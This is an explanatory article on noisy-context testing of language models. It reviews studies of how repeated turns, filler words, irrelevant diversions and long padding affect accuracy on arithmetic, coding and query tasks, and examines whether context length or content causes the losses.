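# Noisy context in language model evaluation: repeated turns, filler and irrelevant content

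## What is a noisy-context test, and what is it meant to show?

A noisy-context test measures whether a language model still solves a task after a tester adds text that should not change the answer. The added text, or noise, may be a repeated message, a filler word such as "um", or a related remark that the task does not need. The tester runs the same model with and without the noise and compares the results.

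A problem from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems, can serve as the example. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, use it to explain their own method. Shortened, and then with one irrelevant sentence added, it reads:

- Clean: Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. When will Jay have 60?
- Noisy: Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Jay's sister is 3 years older than Jay. When will Jay have 60?

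Eight snowballs melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and reaches 60 after five hours. The sister's age doesn't affect the answer, so the test checks whether the model answers "five hours" both times. If the model subtracts the 3, it has used that number only because it appeared in the problem. GSM-IC, a 2023 collection of grade-school problems, applies this design on a larger scale.

### What the model receives

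Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A model's context is all the text it receives before it answers. In a chat, the context consists of turns, and each turn is one message from the user or the model. Some studies count a user message and its reply together as one turn, but "exchange" is a clearer word for that pair.

A chat model does not remember earlier messages by itself, so the application around it usually resends the entire history each time the user writes. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on shortening chat histories, describes this as the default and most widely used approach. In its runs on GSM8K problems spread over several messages, the history averaged 1,260 tokens. The problems are only a few sentences long, so most of the rest must be the model's own replies. An "um" in the third message is therefore sent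 again with every later message, along with the model's reply to it.

Most language models combine the tokens of the context through a mechanism called attention. For the token at position *i*, the network computes a weight *a*<sub>ij</sub> for each position *j* up to and including *i*. The weights sum to one. The network passes on the weighted sum Σ *a*<sub>ij</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub>, where *v*<sub>j</sub> is a list of numbers computed from the token at *j*. Because *j* never exceeds *i*, noise at the end of a conversation cannot alter how the model processed earlier messages, but noise near the start can affect everything that follows. The standard formula does not set the weight of an irrelevant sentence to zero, so the model has to learn in training to give it little weight.

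### Invariance tests before chatbots

The method is older than today's chat models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing procedure borrowed from software engineering, where programmers often test a system without looking inside it by changing an input in a known way and checking how the output changes. CheckList applies this to language with two kinds of test. In an invariance test, the change should not alter the model's output. In a directional test, it should shift the output in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

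One of their invariance tests was already a noise test in the sense used here. It added random web addresses and user names to tweets about airlines and measured how often this changed a model's sentiment prediction. Across five models, three of them commercial products, the failure rate ranged from 7.4% to 24.8%. A directional test on the same task added a phrase such as "You are lame." and checked that the prediction did not become more positive. Google's commercial model failed this test 34.6% of the time.

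An invariance test compares a model's outputs with each other, which saves the work of writing an answer key. However, a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer twice. Tests on chat models more often use tasks with known answers and measure the change in accuracy.

Chat models generate text partly at random, so they may answer the same prompt differently each time. Laban and colleagues measured this variation by running each instruction ten times and taking the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the whole task in one message and no noise, the gap averaged 17.8 points out of 100 at the usual randomness setting and 2.8 at the lowest. A tester who runs the clean and noisy versions only once each can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the noise.

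### Two neighbouring kinds of test

Noisy-context tests overlap with "needle in a haystack" tests, in which the examiner hides a fact in a very long document and asks the model for it. Both include text that should not change the answer. Needle tests mostly measure whether the model can find the fact, while noisy-context tests usually keep the text short enough that the relevant information is easy to find, and measure whether the model can still do the task.

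A good score on a needle test is poor evidence that a model copes with a messy conversation, because models have improved at the two at different speeds. By 2025 the programmer Simon Willison was noting that models increasingly passed needle tests. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, reran 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They class the trouble with finding facts in the middle of long contexts as "expired", meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remains. They class trouble with instructions spread over several turns only as "weakened".

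Noisy-context tests differ from deliberate attacks in purpose. An attacker looks for any text that makes the model fail, or plants an instruction for it to follow. A noise tester adds text meant to imitate the clutter of ordinary use, without searching for the model's weak points. The distinction is less clear for distractors, which are irrelevant details that a model might wrongly use, and least clear for hard negative distractors, which a tester writes to look relevant to the question. Even hard negative distractors contain no instructions and don't change the correct answer.

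### Sharded conversations

Singh and colleagues tested noise in conversation by adding duplicate turns, filler and on-topic diversions, largely to conversations that Laban and colleagues had built. These conversations are "sharded", meaning that a task that fits in one message is revealed in pieces, or shards. The snowball problem is split into five. The first shard is the question of how long Jay needs to get ready, and the others contain the snowball fight with his sister, the number of snowballs he makes per hour, his target of 60 and the melting rate. The sister is irrelevant to the calculation even in the original problem, so the conversation already contains a little noise before Singh and colleagues add more.

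Laban and colleagues set rules for splitting a task into shards. Together the shards must preserve all the information in the task, the first must state the overall aim, and the rest must make sense in any order. A language model proposed the shards. The team then joined them into a single message, once in order and once shuffled, and kept the task only if a model's score was at least 80% of its score on the original wording. Two authors reviewed every remaining task by hand.

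In the experiment, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It sees the whole task and chooses which shard to reveal next, at most one per message. The tested model is not told that more shards are coming. It may ask a question or attempt an answer, and the software scores each attempt and keeps the best. The conversation ends when an attempt is right or the shards run out. This scoring favours the sharded version, because the model gets several attempts there but only one when it receives the whole task at once.

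The models still did much worse. The team tested 15 models on six tasks, including Python functions, database queries and arithmetic, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, a model's score was 39% lower when the task was sharded than when the model received the whole task in one message. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic.

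Two controls narrow down the cause. When the models received all the shards as a bulleted list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The second control was a translation task in which each message supplied two more sentences of a German document. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed no loss there, although the conversation ran over several exchanges. A model can translate sentence by sentence, but a new condition on a database query may change the whole query. This suggests that the loss comes more from having to combine scattered information than from the number of messages.

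Sharding mainly made the models less consistent. Laban and colleagues define a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Sharding lowered aptitude by about 16% and more than doubled unreliability, so that a good and a bad run of the same conversation differed by some 50 points. Reducing the randomness hardly helped. At the lowest setting, the gap for both GPT-4o models stayed at around 30 points, because one different token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. An inserted "um" is also a small early difference, which is one reason noise might matter more in a conversation than in a single prompt.

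The team traces much of the loss to early guesses. In the coding and arithmetic tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and some tasks may both invite early guesses and be harder to finish. But correct Python programs from sharded conversations were also 27% longer than those from single messages, which fits a model that patches its first draft when it would do better to start again.

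Another experiment is close to a noise test. After the last shard, the simulated user restated every shard in one final message, so the model no longer needed the earlier turns. GPT-4o scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The comparison is imperfect because the final message also told the model that its previous solutions were wrong (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, conference version). Even so, the 14-point gap is hard to explain unless the earlier turns, including the wrong guesses, were still influencing the answer.

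All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* that the committee that gave the paper an award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, discussed this concern and judged the conclusions still relevant. Laban's team has since retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Training can remove much of the weakness. The method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised the small model Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7% to 71.7% on sharded tasks. Yet *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark of 490 scenarios with newer models such as Kimi-K3, still presents the failure to reconcile requirements that build up over a conversation as a central problem. The effect has shrunk,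 and it would be wrong to apply the 39% figure to current systems.

Scores on sharded conversations depend on the set-up. Llama-3.3-70B scored 61.5% on sharded arithmetic in Laban's experiment and 83.5% in the noise-free runs of Singh and colleagues, who added a language model as a judge where simple answer matching fell short. A noise test on sharded conversations should therefore use a clean baseline measured in the same set-up.

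### Ignoring noise and ignoring context

The invariance test checks whether *f*(*x* + *n*) = *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to task *x* and *n* is the noise. A model that ignores its input will always pass. For example, a model that replied "five hours" to every question would pass because no remark about a sister could change its answer.

A noisy-context test can check for memorised answers by also changing a detail that affects the answer. If 3 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, the pile grows by only 8 an hour and Jay needs seven and a half hours. A model that recalls the published problem instead of working from the context will still answer five. Memorisation is a practical concern because GSM8K is public, and Laban and colleagues list memorised benchmark answers among the reasons an early guess may turn out right.

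Ribeiro and colleagues' results include a real example of this. They tested whether two models, BERT and RoBERTa, could tell if pairs of questions were duplicates. Changing a person's name in both questions should not change the answer, and BERT failed this test 11.8% of the time and RoBERTa 9.4%. Changing the name in only one question should make the pair different, and the models failed this test 35.1% and 30.1% of the time. The second result suggests that the models did well on the first test partly because they gave names too little weight.

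Reporting accuracy on the clean task rules out the simplest version of this problem, because a model that always gave the same answer would score close to zero. Sharded tasks also help, because no single early message contains everything the model needs. It is harder to detect a model that neglects only part of the conversation. In Laban's summarising task, the user supplied new documents with each message. By the eighth exchange, 20% of the citations went to the newest documents, compared with 8% each to those from the second and third exchanges. Noise in those middle exchanges might do little harm, and the model would look robust because it was overlooking useful documents in the same place.

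## How are noisy turns added to a conversation, and how much do they cost?

Singh and colleagues tested noise by adding one or two messages to a conversation. Repeats and fillers lowered average accuracy by 2.5 to 3 points, and remarks on the topic lowered it by about 7.9 points. Singh and colleagues count a user message and the model's reply as one turn, so each added turn includes an extra reply as well as an extra message.

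The team ran the test mainly to check its own method of shortening chat histories, and analyzed the noise only briefly. Much of what follows about the size and meaning of the drops is inferred from the published rules and figures.

### The insertion rules

None of the three procedures puts anything before the first user message, which states the aim of the task.

For repetition infusion, the program picks messages at random, excluding the first and last, and repeats each one once, right after the original. For filler injection, it picks from every message except the first and inserts a random filler such as "Um.", "Well." or "Hmm." just before each one picked. For contextual diversion, it again excludes the first and last messages. A GPT model writes a new message based on each one picked, and the program inserts the new message right after the one it is based on.

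Under these rules, the user's last message is always a real part of the task, so the model always receives something useful after the noise. Ending the conversation with "ok" would be a different and possibly harder test.

The prompt for writing diversions specifies "related but distracting information" and includes one example. In the example, the user asks which meeting rooms are free next week. The sample diversion has three sentences: rooms are in high demand, other locations or a virtual meeting may be worth considering, and it helps to check amenities such as video equipment. Under the prompt, the new text must not make the instructions clearer, but the correct answer does not have to stay the same. The model writing the diversion sees only the chosen message, not the rest of the task.

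### One conversation in three versions

Singh and colleagues illustrate the procedures with a conversation of four user messages. The user asks for a prime factorization, gives the number 4567, adds the number 7890, and finally asks for the results in a "dictionary" style, which pairs labels with values. The conversation appears to come from BFCL, a set of function-calling tasks in which the model writes calls to a software tool instead of factorizing the numbers itself. The correct answer would then be two calls, one for each number, with the requested format setting.

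In the repetition version, the user sends the message about 4567 twice in a row. In the filler version, the user says "ok" after giving 7890 and before asking for the format. The diversion goes in the same place as the "ok". It is a 51-word remark that people enjoy making decorative pieces with factorization patterns and that the latest hardware might help anyone who factorizes often, but that this doesn't necessarily influence the result. The four original messages total 31 words.

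The repeated turn, unlike the "ok", might be read as a new request. A user who says twice to start with 4567 could want the tool to run twice, and a model that wrote a third call would probably fail an exact match. Singh and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. The diversion contains no number or format that could end up in a call, so a model that failed on this version would not simply have copied a wrong value from the noise.

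### What the noise cost

The test covered six models, all from 2025 or earlier: Grok-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Maverick and Llama-4-Scout. The tasks came from four sharded datasets, and the randomness setting was close to its lowest value. The table gives the six models' average accuracy, in per cent, when they received the full history. The bottom row is a simple mean of the four tasks.

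| Task | Repetition | Filler | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 85.80 | 84.77 | 82.92 |
| Function calls (BFCL) | 63.45 | 64.02 | 59.77 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 70.81 | 74.40 | 66.67 |
| Database queries (Spider) | 67.68 | 63.13 | 57.07 |
| Mean | 71.94 | 71.58 | 66.61 |

The published results by task have no column for the clean conversations. Singh and colleagues give only the average drops, about 7.88% for diversion and 2.5–3% for repetition and filler, without saying whether these are percentage points or proportions of the clean score. They are almost certainly percentage points, because adding them to the mean noisy scores gives a clean score of about 74.5 in all three cases. If they were proportions, the clean score would be 73.8 for repetition and filler but 72.3 for diversion, and there was presumably only one clean score.

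Without clean scores for each task, we can't tell which task suffered most from noise, but we can still compare the kinds of noise. Diversion gave the lowest score on every task. Models scored below their average for the other two kinds by 2.4 points on arithmetic, 4.0 on function calls, 5.9 on Python and 8.3 on database queries. Neither repetition nor filler was consistently worse than the other. Models scored 4.6 points higher with repetition than with filler on database queries, but 3.6 points lower on Python.

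The team also tested conversations in which the user asks for successive refinements of an answer. A language model rated the replies out of ten, and the average was 5.67 with repeats, 5.70 with fillers and 5.01 with diversions. However, it rated the reply at every turn, including replies to the diversions themselves. Those ratings may have lowered the diversion average even if the tested model handled the refinements equally well.

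Singh and colleagues also varied the number of diversions from one to five, and accuracy with the full history fell as the number rose. The insertion rule complicates this result. Each diversion follows a different middle message, so a conversation needs at least seven user messages to take five diversions, and many of the test conversations are shorter. Either the team relaxed the rule or the five-diversion score comes only from longer conversations. If the set of conversations changed with the number of diversions, part of the decline may come from harder tasks.

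### Extra attempts at the answer

On the four tasks in the table, Singh and colleagues keep Laban's scoring rule, under which one right answer at any point is enough. The model replies to every noisy message, and each reply may contain another attempt. This is quite likely on database queries and function calls, where Laban and colleagues found that models usually attempted an answer from the first message, before they had the details.

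The extra attempt helps less than it might seem, because the noise always comes before the last real message, so the model is answering with part of the task missing. It can succeed only if the missing part doesn't matter or if it guesses correctly. In the snowball problem, the missing part wouldn't matter if the remark about the sister came last. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra attempt rescues one in twenty of the conversations the model would otherwise fail. At 70% accuracy that adds 1.5 points, so a measured drop of 3 points would mean the true drop was 4.5.

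The scoring rule also counts a conversation as solved if the model gives the right answer early and then abandons it after a diversion, although that failure matters to users. Singh and colleagues do not discuss either effect in connection with the noise test, but both suggest that their figures understate the damage to the model's final answer.

### Newer models, with only the last reply scored

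A later experiment, reported in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), avoids both problems. It adapted 414 of Laban's sharded tasks, covering the same four kinds of work, and scored only the final reply. The eight main models tested include GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

In the "neutral" condition, the user asks two questions about a detail already given. For example, in a problem about a chef who bought four bags of onions, the user asks how the number of bags enters the calculation, and then why it is important. The questions add no facts, and automated checks confirmed that they did not reveal the value in question. Average accuracy still fell by 4.43 points, from 55.43% to 51.00%, and all eight models lost some accuracy.

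Recent models clearly still lose points when noisy turns are added, but the losses varied so much that the average of 4.43 points describes hardly any of them well. Averaging the published scores by task gives a drop of 12 points on Python, 4.1 on function calls, 2.1 on arithmetic and none on database queries. On Python, Gemini 3.7 Flash fell by 31 points, Claude Sonnet 5 by 30 and the smaller Gemma-4-26B by 22. Those three results account for more than half of the net loss across the experiment. GPT-5.6-Luna lost only one point on the same tasks.

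Chen and colleagues do not explain why scores fell on Python. The two questions in those tasks are about the function's required name, and a program with the wrong name fails. Some of the lost points could therefore come from naming slips in otherwise working code. The database result is also puzzling, because in the earlier test diversions caused their largest extra drop in scores on database queries. The two kinds of message differ, but it would be unwise to assume that one task is generally more sensitive to noise than another.

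Chen and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes as the questions accumulate. On four smaller models, average accuracy was 47.58% with no added questions and 43.95%, 41.53%, 40.12% and 39.45% after one, two, three and four pairs. Most of the drop came early, with the first pair lowering accuracy by 3.6 points and the fourth by 0.7.

Their arithmetic scoring has a weakness because it treats the last number in a reply as the answer. Singh and colleagues had found a similar rule unreliable, since it rejects a reply that gives the price as 78 dollars "for the 5 items" because the last number is 5. If extra questions make the final reply wordier, the rule could count some correct answers as errors.

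### Diversions that sound like requirements

Some diversions probably change the correct answer. In a sharded conversation, nearly every user message adds something to the task, so it is reasonable for a model to treat a diversion as part of the task too.

In the meeting-room example, a user asks for a room and then mentions that it helps to check for video equipment. The user may well want a room with video equipment, and a human assistant might add that to the search, but a model that did so would fail the test. The remark about decorative factorization patterns is much less likely to change the correct answer, but a model wrote the diversions one at a time and their quality probably varied. Singh and colleagues do not describe any check that the original answers remained correct. They also do not sort the wrong answers by cause, so it is unclear how many contain material from a diversion.

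Chen and colleagues looked for such material in a condition where the user proposes a change to the task and then rejects it. This condition adds as many messages as the two neutral questions, but it lowered accuracy by 8.06 points, compared with 4.43 for the questions. They examined the wrong replies to problems that the same model had solved without the interruption. Across ten models, 59.63% of those replies contained the rejected content. In one problem, Jairus earns 80 cents a task and Jenny earns 50, and the model has to work out how much more Jairus earns when each completes 20 tasks. The user suggests 90 cents for Jairus and then withdraws the suggestion. GPT-5.6-Luna used the 90 cents anyway and answered 8 dollars instead of 6.

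That is plainly an error, because the user withdrew the change. The user doesn't withdraw a diversion, so the model has to infer that the remark is irrelevant. Some of the 7.88 points may therefore reflect a sensible reading of an ambiguous message. Checking the failed conversations by hand would show how many.

### Context length as an explanation

Singh and colleagues say their accuracy drops agree with earlier work by Levy and colleagues, in which longer inputs reduced accuracy, and extend it to conversations. Their experiment can't show that length caused the drops, because length and content vary together. A filler adds about one word, the repeat in the factorization example adds nine, and the diversion, the only one of the three that introduces new material, adds 51.

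The model's replies also make the comparison harder. Singh and colleagues do not report how long the replies to noisy messages were, but a short message can draw a long answer. In another of their sample conversations, the user wants to know how far Elvis is from his house. When the user says in six words that Elvis drives west for 5 hours, the model replies with about a hundred words, assuming a speed of 60 miles per hour and concluding that he is 300 miles away. The reply to an "um" could likewise add far more text to the context than the "um" itself, and some of that text could be wrong.

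The results by task don't show which explanation is right either. The extra drop in performance from diversions was smallest on arithmetic, where Llama-3.3-70B's history averaged 1,260 tokens, and largest on database queries, where it averaged 105. Relative length could explain this, since 51 words are a large addition to a short conversation, but content could explain it equally well, since the irrelevant remark is then a larger share of what the model reads.

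Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that added content can lower accuracy even when it is short. They gave models the whole task in one message and added the rejected proposal at the end, so there was no extra turn or reply. In the onion problem, the addition is 27 words long. Average accuracy fell 7.5 points, from 91.73% to 84.21%, almost as large a drop as Singh and colleagues found for diversions. That drop is hard to attribute to the length of so short an addition. However, a rival value for a number in the problem is more likely to mislead a model than a remark about decorative patterns, so the result doesn't prove that diversions work in the same way.

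Laban and colleagues split 31 tasks into between two and eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models did worse once a task was split in two, but further splitting made little difference, so the number of messages alone does not convincingly explain the drop.

The model's extra replies are a more plausible cause. In Laban's experiment, conversations with the shortest replies averaged 55.3 on Python, while those with the longest averaged 42.5. On database queries the averages were 43.8 and 31.3, but on function calls the conversations with the shortest replies scored lowest. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a related problem, context pollution, in which errors in a model's replies carry over into later ones. An "ok" that prompts another bad draft, even a short one, could do harm in this way.

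A tester could check this by fixing the reply to every noisy message as "OK". If the drop for fillers disappeared, the model's own replies would be the likely cause. To isolate the effect of content, the tester could replace each diversion with a passage of the same length on an unrelated subject. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of long answers to factual questions, is closer to this design. It keeps the final question and changes only the previous turn, which is either correct but unrelated, wrong and unrelated, or wrong and related. It also presents each history both as a chat and as one long prompt, which separates the effect of the content from that of the chat format.

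### How certain are the drops?

The test sets are small, with 53 conversations for function calls, 66 for arithmetic and 45 for Python. The database set has 107, but the noise test seems to have used fewer. All the published database scores in that test correspond to whole numbers out of 198, which would be 33 conversations for each of the six models. If the clean average came from all 107, some of the reported drop comes from the change in conversations. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the three kinds of noise, since all three appear to use the same number of conversations.

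For one model with 60% accuracy on 53 conversations, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 53), or about 6.7 percentage points. Averaging over six models reduces the error, but by less than averaging over six independent samples would, because the models are all tested on the same conversations.

Comparing each conversation with its own noisy version also helps, because only conversations whose result changes affect the drop in accuracy. But small counts are still a problem. If noise turns five of the 53 conversations from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 5.7 points, yet seven tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time.

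Singh and colleagues report no significance test for the drops caused by noise. They did run a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare full and shortened histories on clean conversations.

A rough calculation suggests what a test might find. If noise changes 15% of results, the changes have a correlation of 0.2 between models, and the database set has 33 conversations, the standard error of the average drop is about 1.6 points. The drop for diversion would then be nearly five standard errors, while those for repetition and filler would be less than two. The gap between diversion and the other two is about five points, or about three standard errors, and doesn't depend on the clean baseline. On these assumptions, there is good evidence that diversions hurt but only weak evidence that an occasional "um" or repeated message does.

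## Is the damage caused by length or by content?

Both length and content can lower accuracy, but length alone probably explains little of the loss from one or two short turns. The experiments that show clear harm from length add thousands of tokens, while a diversion and its reply might add two hundred.

To separate the effects of length and content, a tester keeps the task fixed and varies the padding, the text added to make a prompt longer. Adding more of the same harmless text tests the effect of length, and replacing it with different text of the same length tests the effect of content. Harmless text is hard to find, since even a long run of blank spaces is unusual input that may confuse a model. Padding placed between the facts and the question also moves them apart, so a drop in performance may come from that distance rather than the total length.

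### Two facts in up to 3,000 tokens

*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) introduced FLenQA, a set of true-or-false questions built for this purpose. Each answer depends on two facts. In one example, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, and the question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian. Other questions ask whether someone is in a room with a marble floor, or whether a conclusion follows from a rule and two facts.

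GPT-4 expanded each fact into a paragraph that added no new information, which made the shortest prompts about 250 tokens long. The team then padded these prompts to roughly 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens with copies of the prompt's own two paragraphs, paragraphs from other questions of the same type, or passages from books.

With irrelevant padding, the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over chance. The two facts were separated in these prompts. Most models did better when the facts were next to each other, but accuracy still fell noticeably beyond 500 tokens.

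The copies provide the best evidence in this experiment that length matters. At 3,000 tokens, each key paragraph appears about a dozen times, so the model can hardly miss the facts, and nothing in the prompt is irrelevant. All five models still lost accuracy, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than they did with irrelevant text. However, some of the loss may come from how strange so much repetition is in a prompt.

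Content mattered too. For most models, book passages did more harm than paragraphs from similar questions. Levy and his co-authors were surprised, because they had expected unrelated text to be easier to ignore. The similar paragraphs did less harm possibly because they were about other people, so a name was enough to rule them out. The book passages were continuous prose, with the two key paragraphs inserted in the middle of a story.

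The longer prompts also changed how the models failed. Some models replied more often that the text did not contain enough information, and some leaned towards answering "false". When told to reason step by step, models left out one of the two facts more often in longer prompts, and those replies were more likely to be wrong.

Newer models largely succeed on this test. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that Phi-4-reasoning and OpenAI's o3-mini, which write out long reasoning before they answer, handled the longer FLenQA prompts well regardless of where the facts appeared. The conventional models Phi-4 and GPT-4o were less robust.

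### Thirty thousand tokens before the question

A long prompt might lower accuracy simply because the model fails to find the facts. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out. They split each problem into evidence and a question, put the evidence first, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of padding before the question. The layout resembles a long chat in which the user returns to something from the beginning.

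The tasks were GSM8K arithmetic, HumanEval programming, MMLU multiple-choice exam questions, and a simple addition task written for the study. In the addition task, the evidence listed the values of 50 variables and the model had to add three of them. For GSM8K, the evidence included worked steps towards the solution.

To check retrieval, the team asked the model in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays by the investor Paul Graham as padding, Llama-3.1-8B recited 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, the same share as without padding. But its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

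Retrieval was imperfect in other cases. At 30,000 tokens, Mistral-7B's recitation score on MMLU dropped by 28.9 points. But accuracy often fell well before recitation did. With 7,500 tokens of essays, Llama lost 59 points on the addition task but only 8 on reciting it.

The recitation check shows that a model can find the evidence when told to copy it, but not that the model found it while solving the problem. On MMLU, the instructions allowed the model to answer with only the number of the chosen option, so it could not write out the evidence first.

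Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces. In another experiment, they masked the padding so that the model gave it no attention. They also moved the spaces in front of the evidence, which put the evidence next to the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of each type of padding.

| Model and task | Essays | Spaces | Masked padding | Spaces before evidence |
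|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, addition | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral, addition | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

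Essays did more harm than spaces in every row, so content mattered even when length was the same. The distance between the evidence and the question also mattered on some tasks. On addition, Llama lost 48 points when the spaces separated the evidence from the question and 20 when the spaces came before both. On MMLU, moving the spaces made almost no difference.

Three commercial models, which the team tested only with spaces, were much steadier. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved every addition problem at every length. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1.0 on MMLU. Gemini gained 6.2 points on GSM8K and lost 3.9 on MMLU. Its HumanEval score was down 11.0 points at 7,500 tokens but only 1.8 at 30,000, so the loss did not grow steadily with length. The team ran each experiment once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

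Claude was the exception. It lost 6.0 points on GSM8K and 4.8 on HumanEval, but its MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so Claude must often have failed to give a usable answer, which is probably not a failure of reasoning. The paper gives Claude's version as 3.5 in one place and 3.7 in another. The addition scores it reports for Claude are identical to the HumanEval scores, most likely by mistake, so it is safer to ignore them.

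### Problems with blank and hidden padding

With masking, the model can attend only to the evidence and the question, but the distance between them doesn't change. Each token has a position number, and models such as Llama use the distance between two positions when they calculate attention. With 30,000 masked tokens in between, the question is still 30,000 positions after the evidence. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a large gap, not the effect of a long text.

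The table suggests that the gap itself may cause harm. Llama lost more with masked padding than with visible spaces on all four tasks. If masking only removed distractions, it should have done less harm than the visible spaces.

Liu (2026) tested whether length or content causes the damage in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. The model had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. With 32,000 tokens of this padding visible, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96 to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same padding but left the token positions unchanged, accuracy fell to between 48 and 54%. Liu attributes the drop to the resulting gaps in position, which never occur in training.

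Blank spaces may also lower scores. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Liu found no such effect from spaces at about 2,000 tokens.

These results weaken the case that length alone hurts performance but do not settle it. Finding a code is much easier than solving a problem, and Liu did not test MMLU with more than about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, ordinary essays hurt more than spaces, so strange input cannot fully explain the damage there. A clean test of how length affects reasoning would need 30,000 tokens of ordinary, neutral text, with the evidence next to the question.

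Liu's evidence that content causes harm also needs careful interpretation. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, five small models scored between 97 and 100% when only one sentence gave a code for the river in question, and between 25 and 52% when at least one other sentence gave a different code for the same river. Nothing in the prompt showed which code was correct, so the added sentences were contradictions rather than noise. Sentences in the same format about other things did little harm.

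### Different content at the same length

Hard negative distractors avoid that problem because they look relevant but contain no answer. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, placed the passage with the answer in a 128,000-token prompt and varied the share of these distractors. The distractors were Wikipedia passages that a search had returned for the question, after a language model removed any that contained the answer. The rest of the padding was either random Wikipedia passages or a few simple sentences, repeated.

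Accuracy fell most steeply as the share of hard distractors in the padding rose from zero to a tenth. For Qwen2.5-7B on a set of real search questions, with simple sentences as the rest of the padding, that first tenth caused 58% of the total loss. Since the length stayed the same, the loss must come from the content.

Gao and her co-authors also found what looks like an effect of length. They started with about 131,000 tokens, of which about 26,000 were hard distractors and most of the rest were random passages. When they removed random passages until about 47,000 tokens remained, but kept all the hard distractors, accuracy rose. This is better evidence for a length effect than masking provides, because the padding was ordinary, unmasked text.

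In another experiment, Gao and colleagues shortened the prompt while keeping the proportion of hard distractors constant, and accuracy rose again. They attribute this to length alone, but cutting the prompt to a fifth of its size also cut the number of hard distractors to a fifth, so either change could explain the gain.

Another risk in experiments that shorten prompts is that a careless cut may remove evidence along with the padding, as *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out. Losing that evidence can then hide any benefit from removing distractors.

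The kind of padding can matter even when none of it is relevant. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compared accuracy when the task came at the end of a prompt with accuracy when it came in the middle. At 8,000 tokens, with unrelated encyclopedia and news text as padding, the difference was at most 4 points for each of five models. With unanswered questions as padding, the models scored 14 to 76 points lower in the middle than at the end. The other questions may well make it harder for a model to identify the one it should answer. Length also had some effect. With the encyclopedia and news text, a Qwen model that did about as well in both positions at 8,000 tokens scored 29 points lower in the middle at 32,000.

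### A few hundred extra tokens

Most of these experiments use far more padding than a short conversation contains. Dhara and Sheth (2026) used less in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*. They took 200 questions from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a single passage, and 200 from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several documents. For each question, they kept up to 256 tokens of text around the answer, then added passages from other questions in the same dataset until the context reached 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens.

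GPT-4.1's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 57.5% at 256 tokens to 30.5% at 2,048, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 50.5% to 26.0%. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1 lost 6.5 points and GPT-4.1-mini lost 2.5. Most of the HotpotQA loss came early. GPT-4.1 lost 17 points there with the first 256 added tokens, compared with 4.5 on SQuAD.

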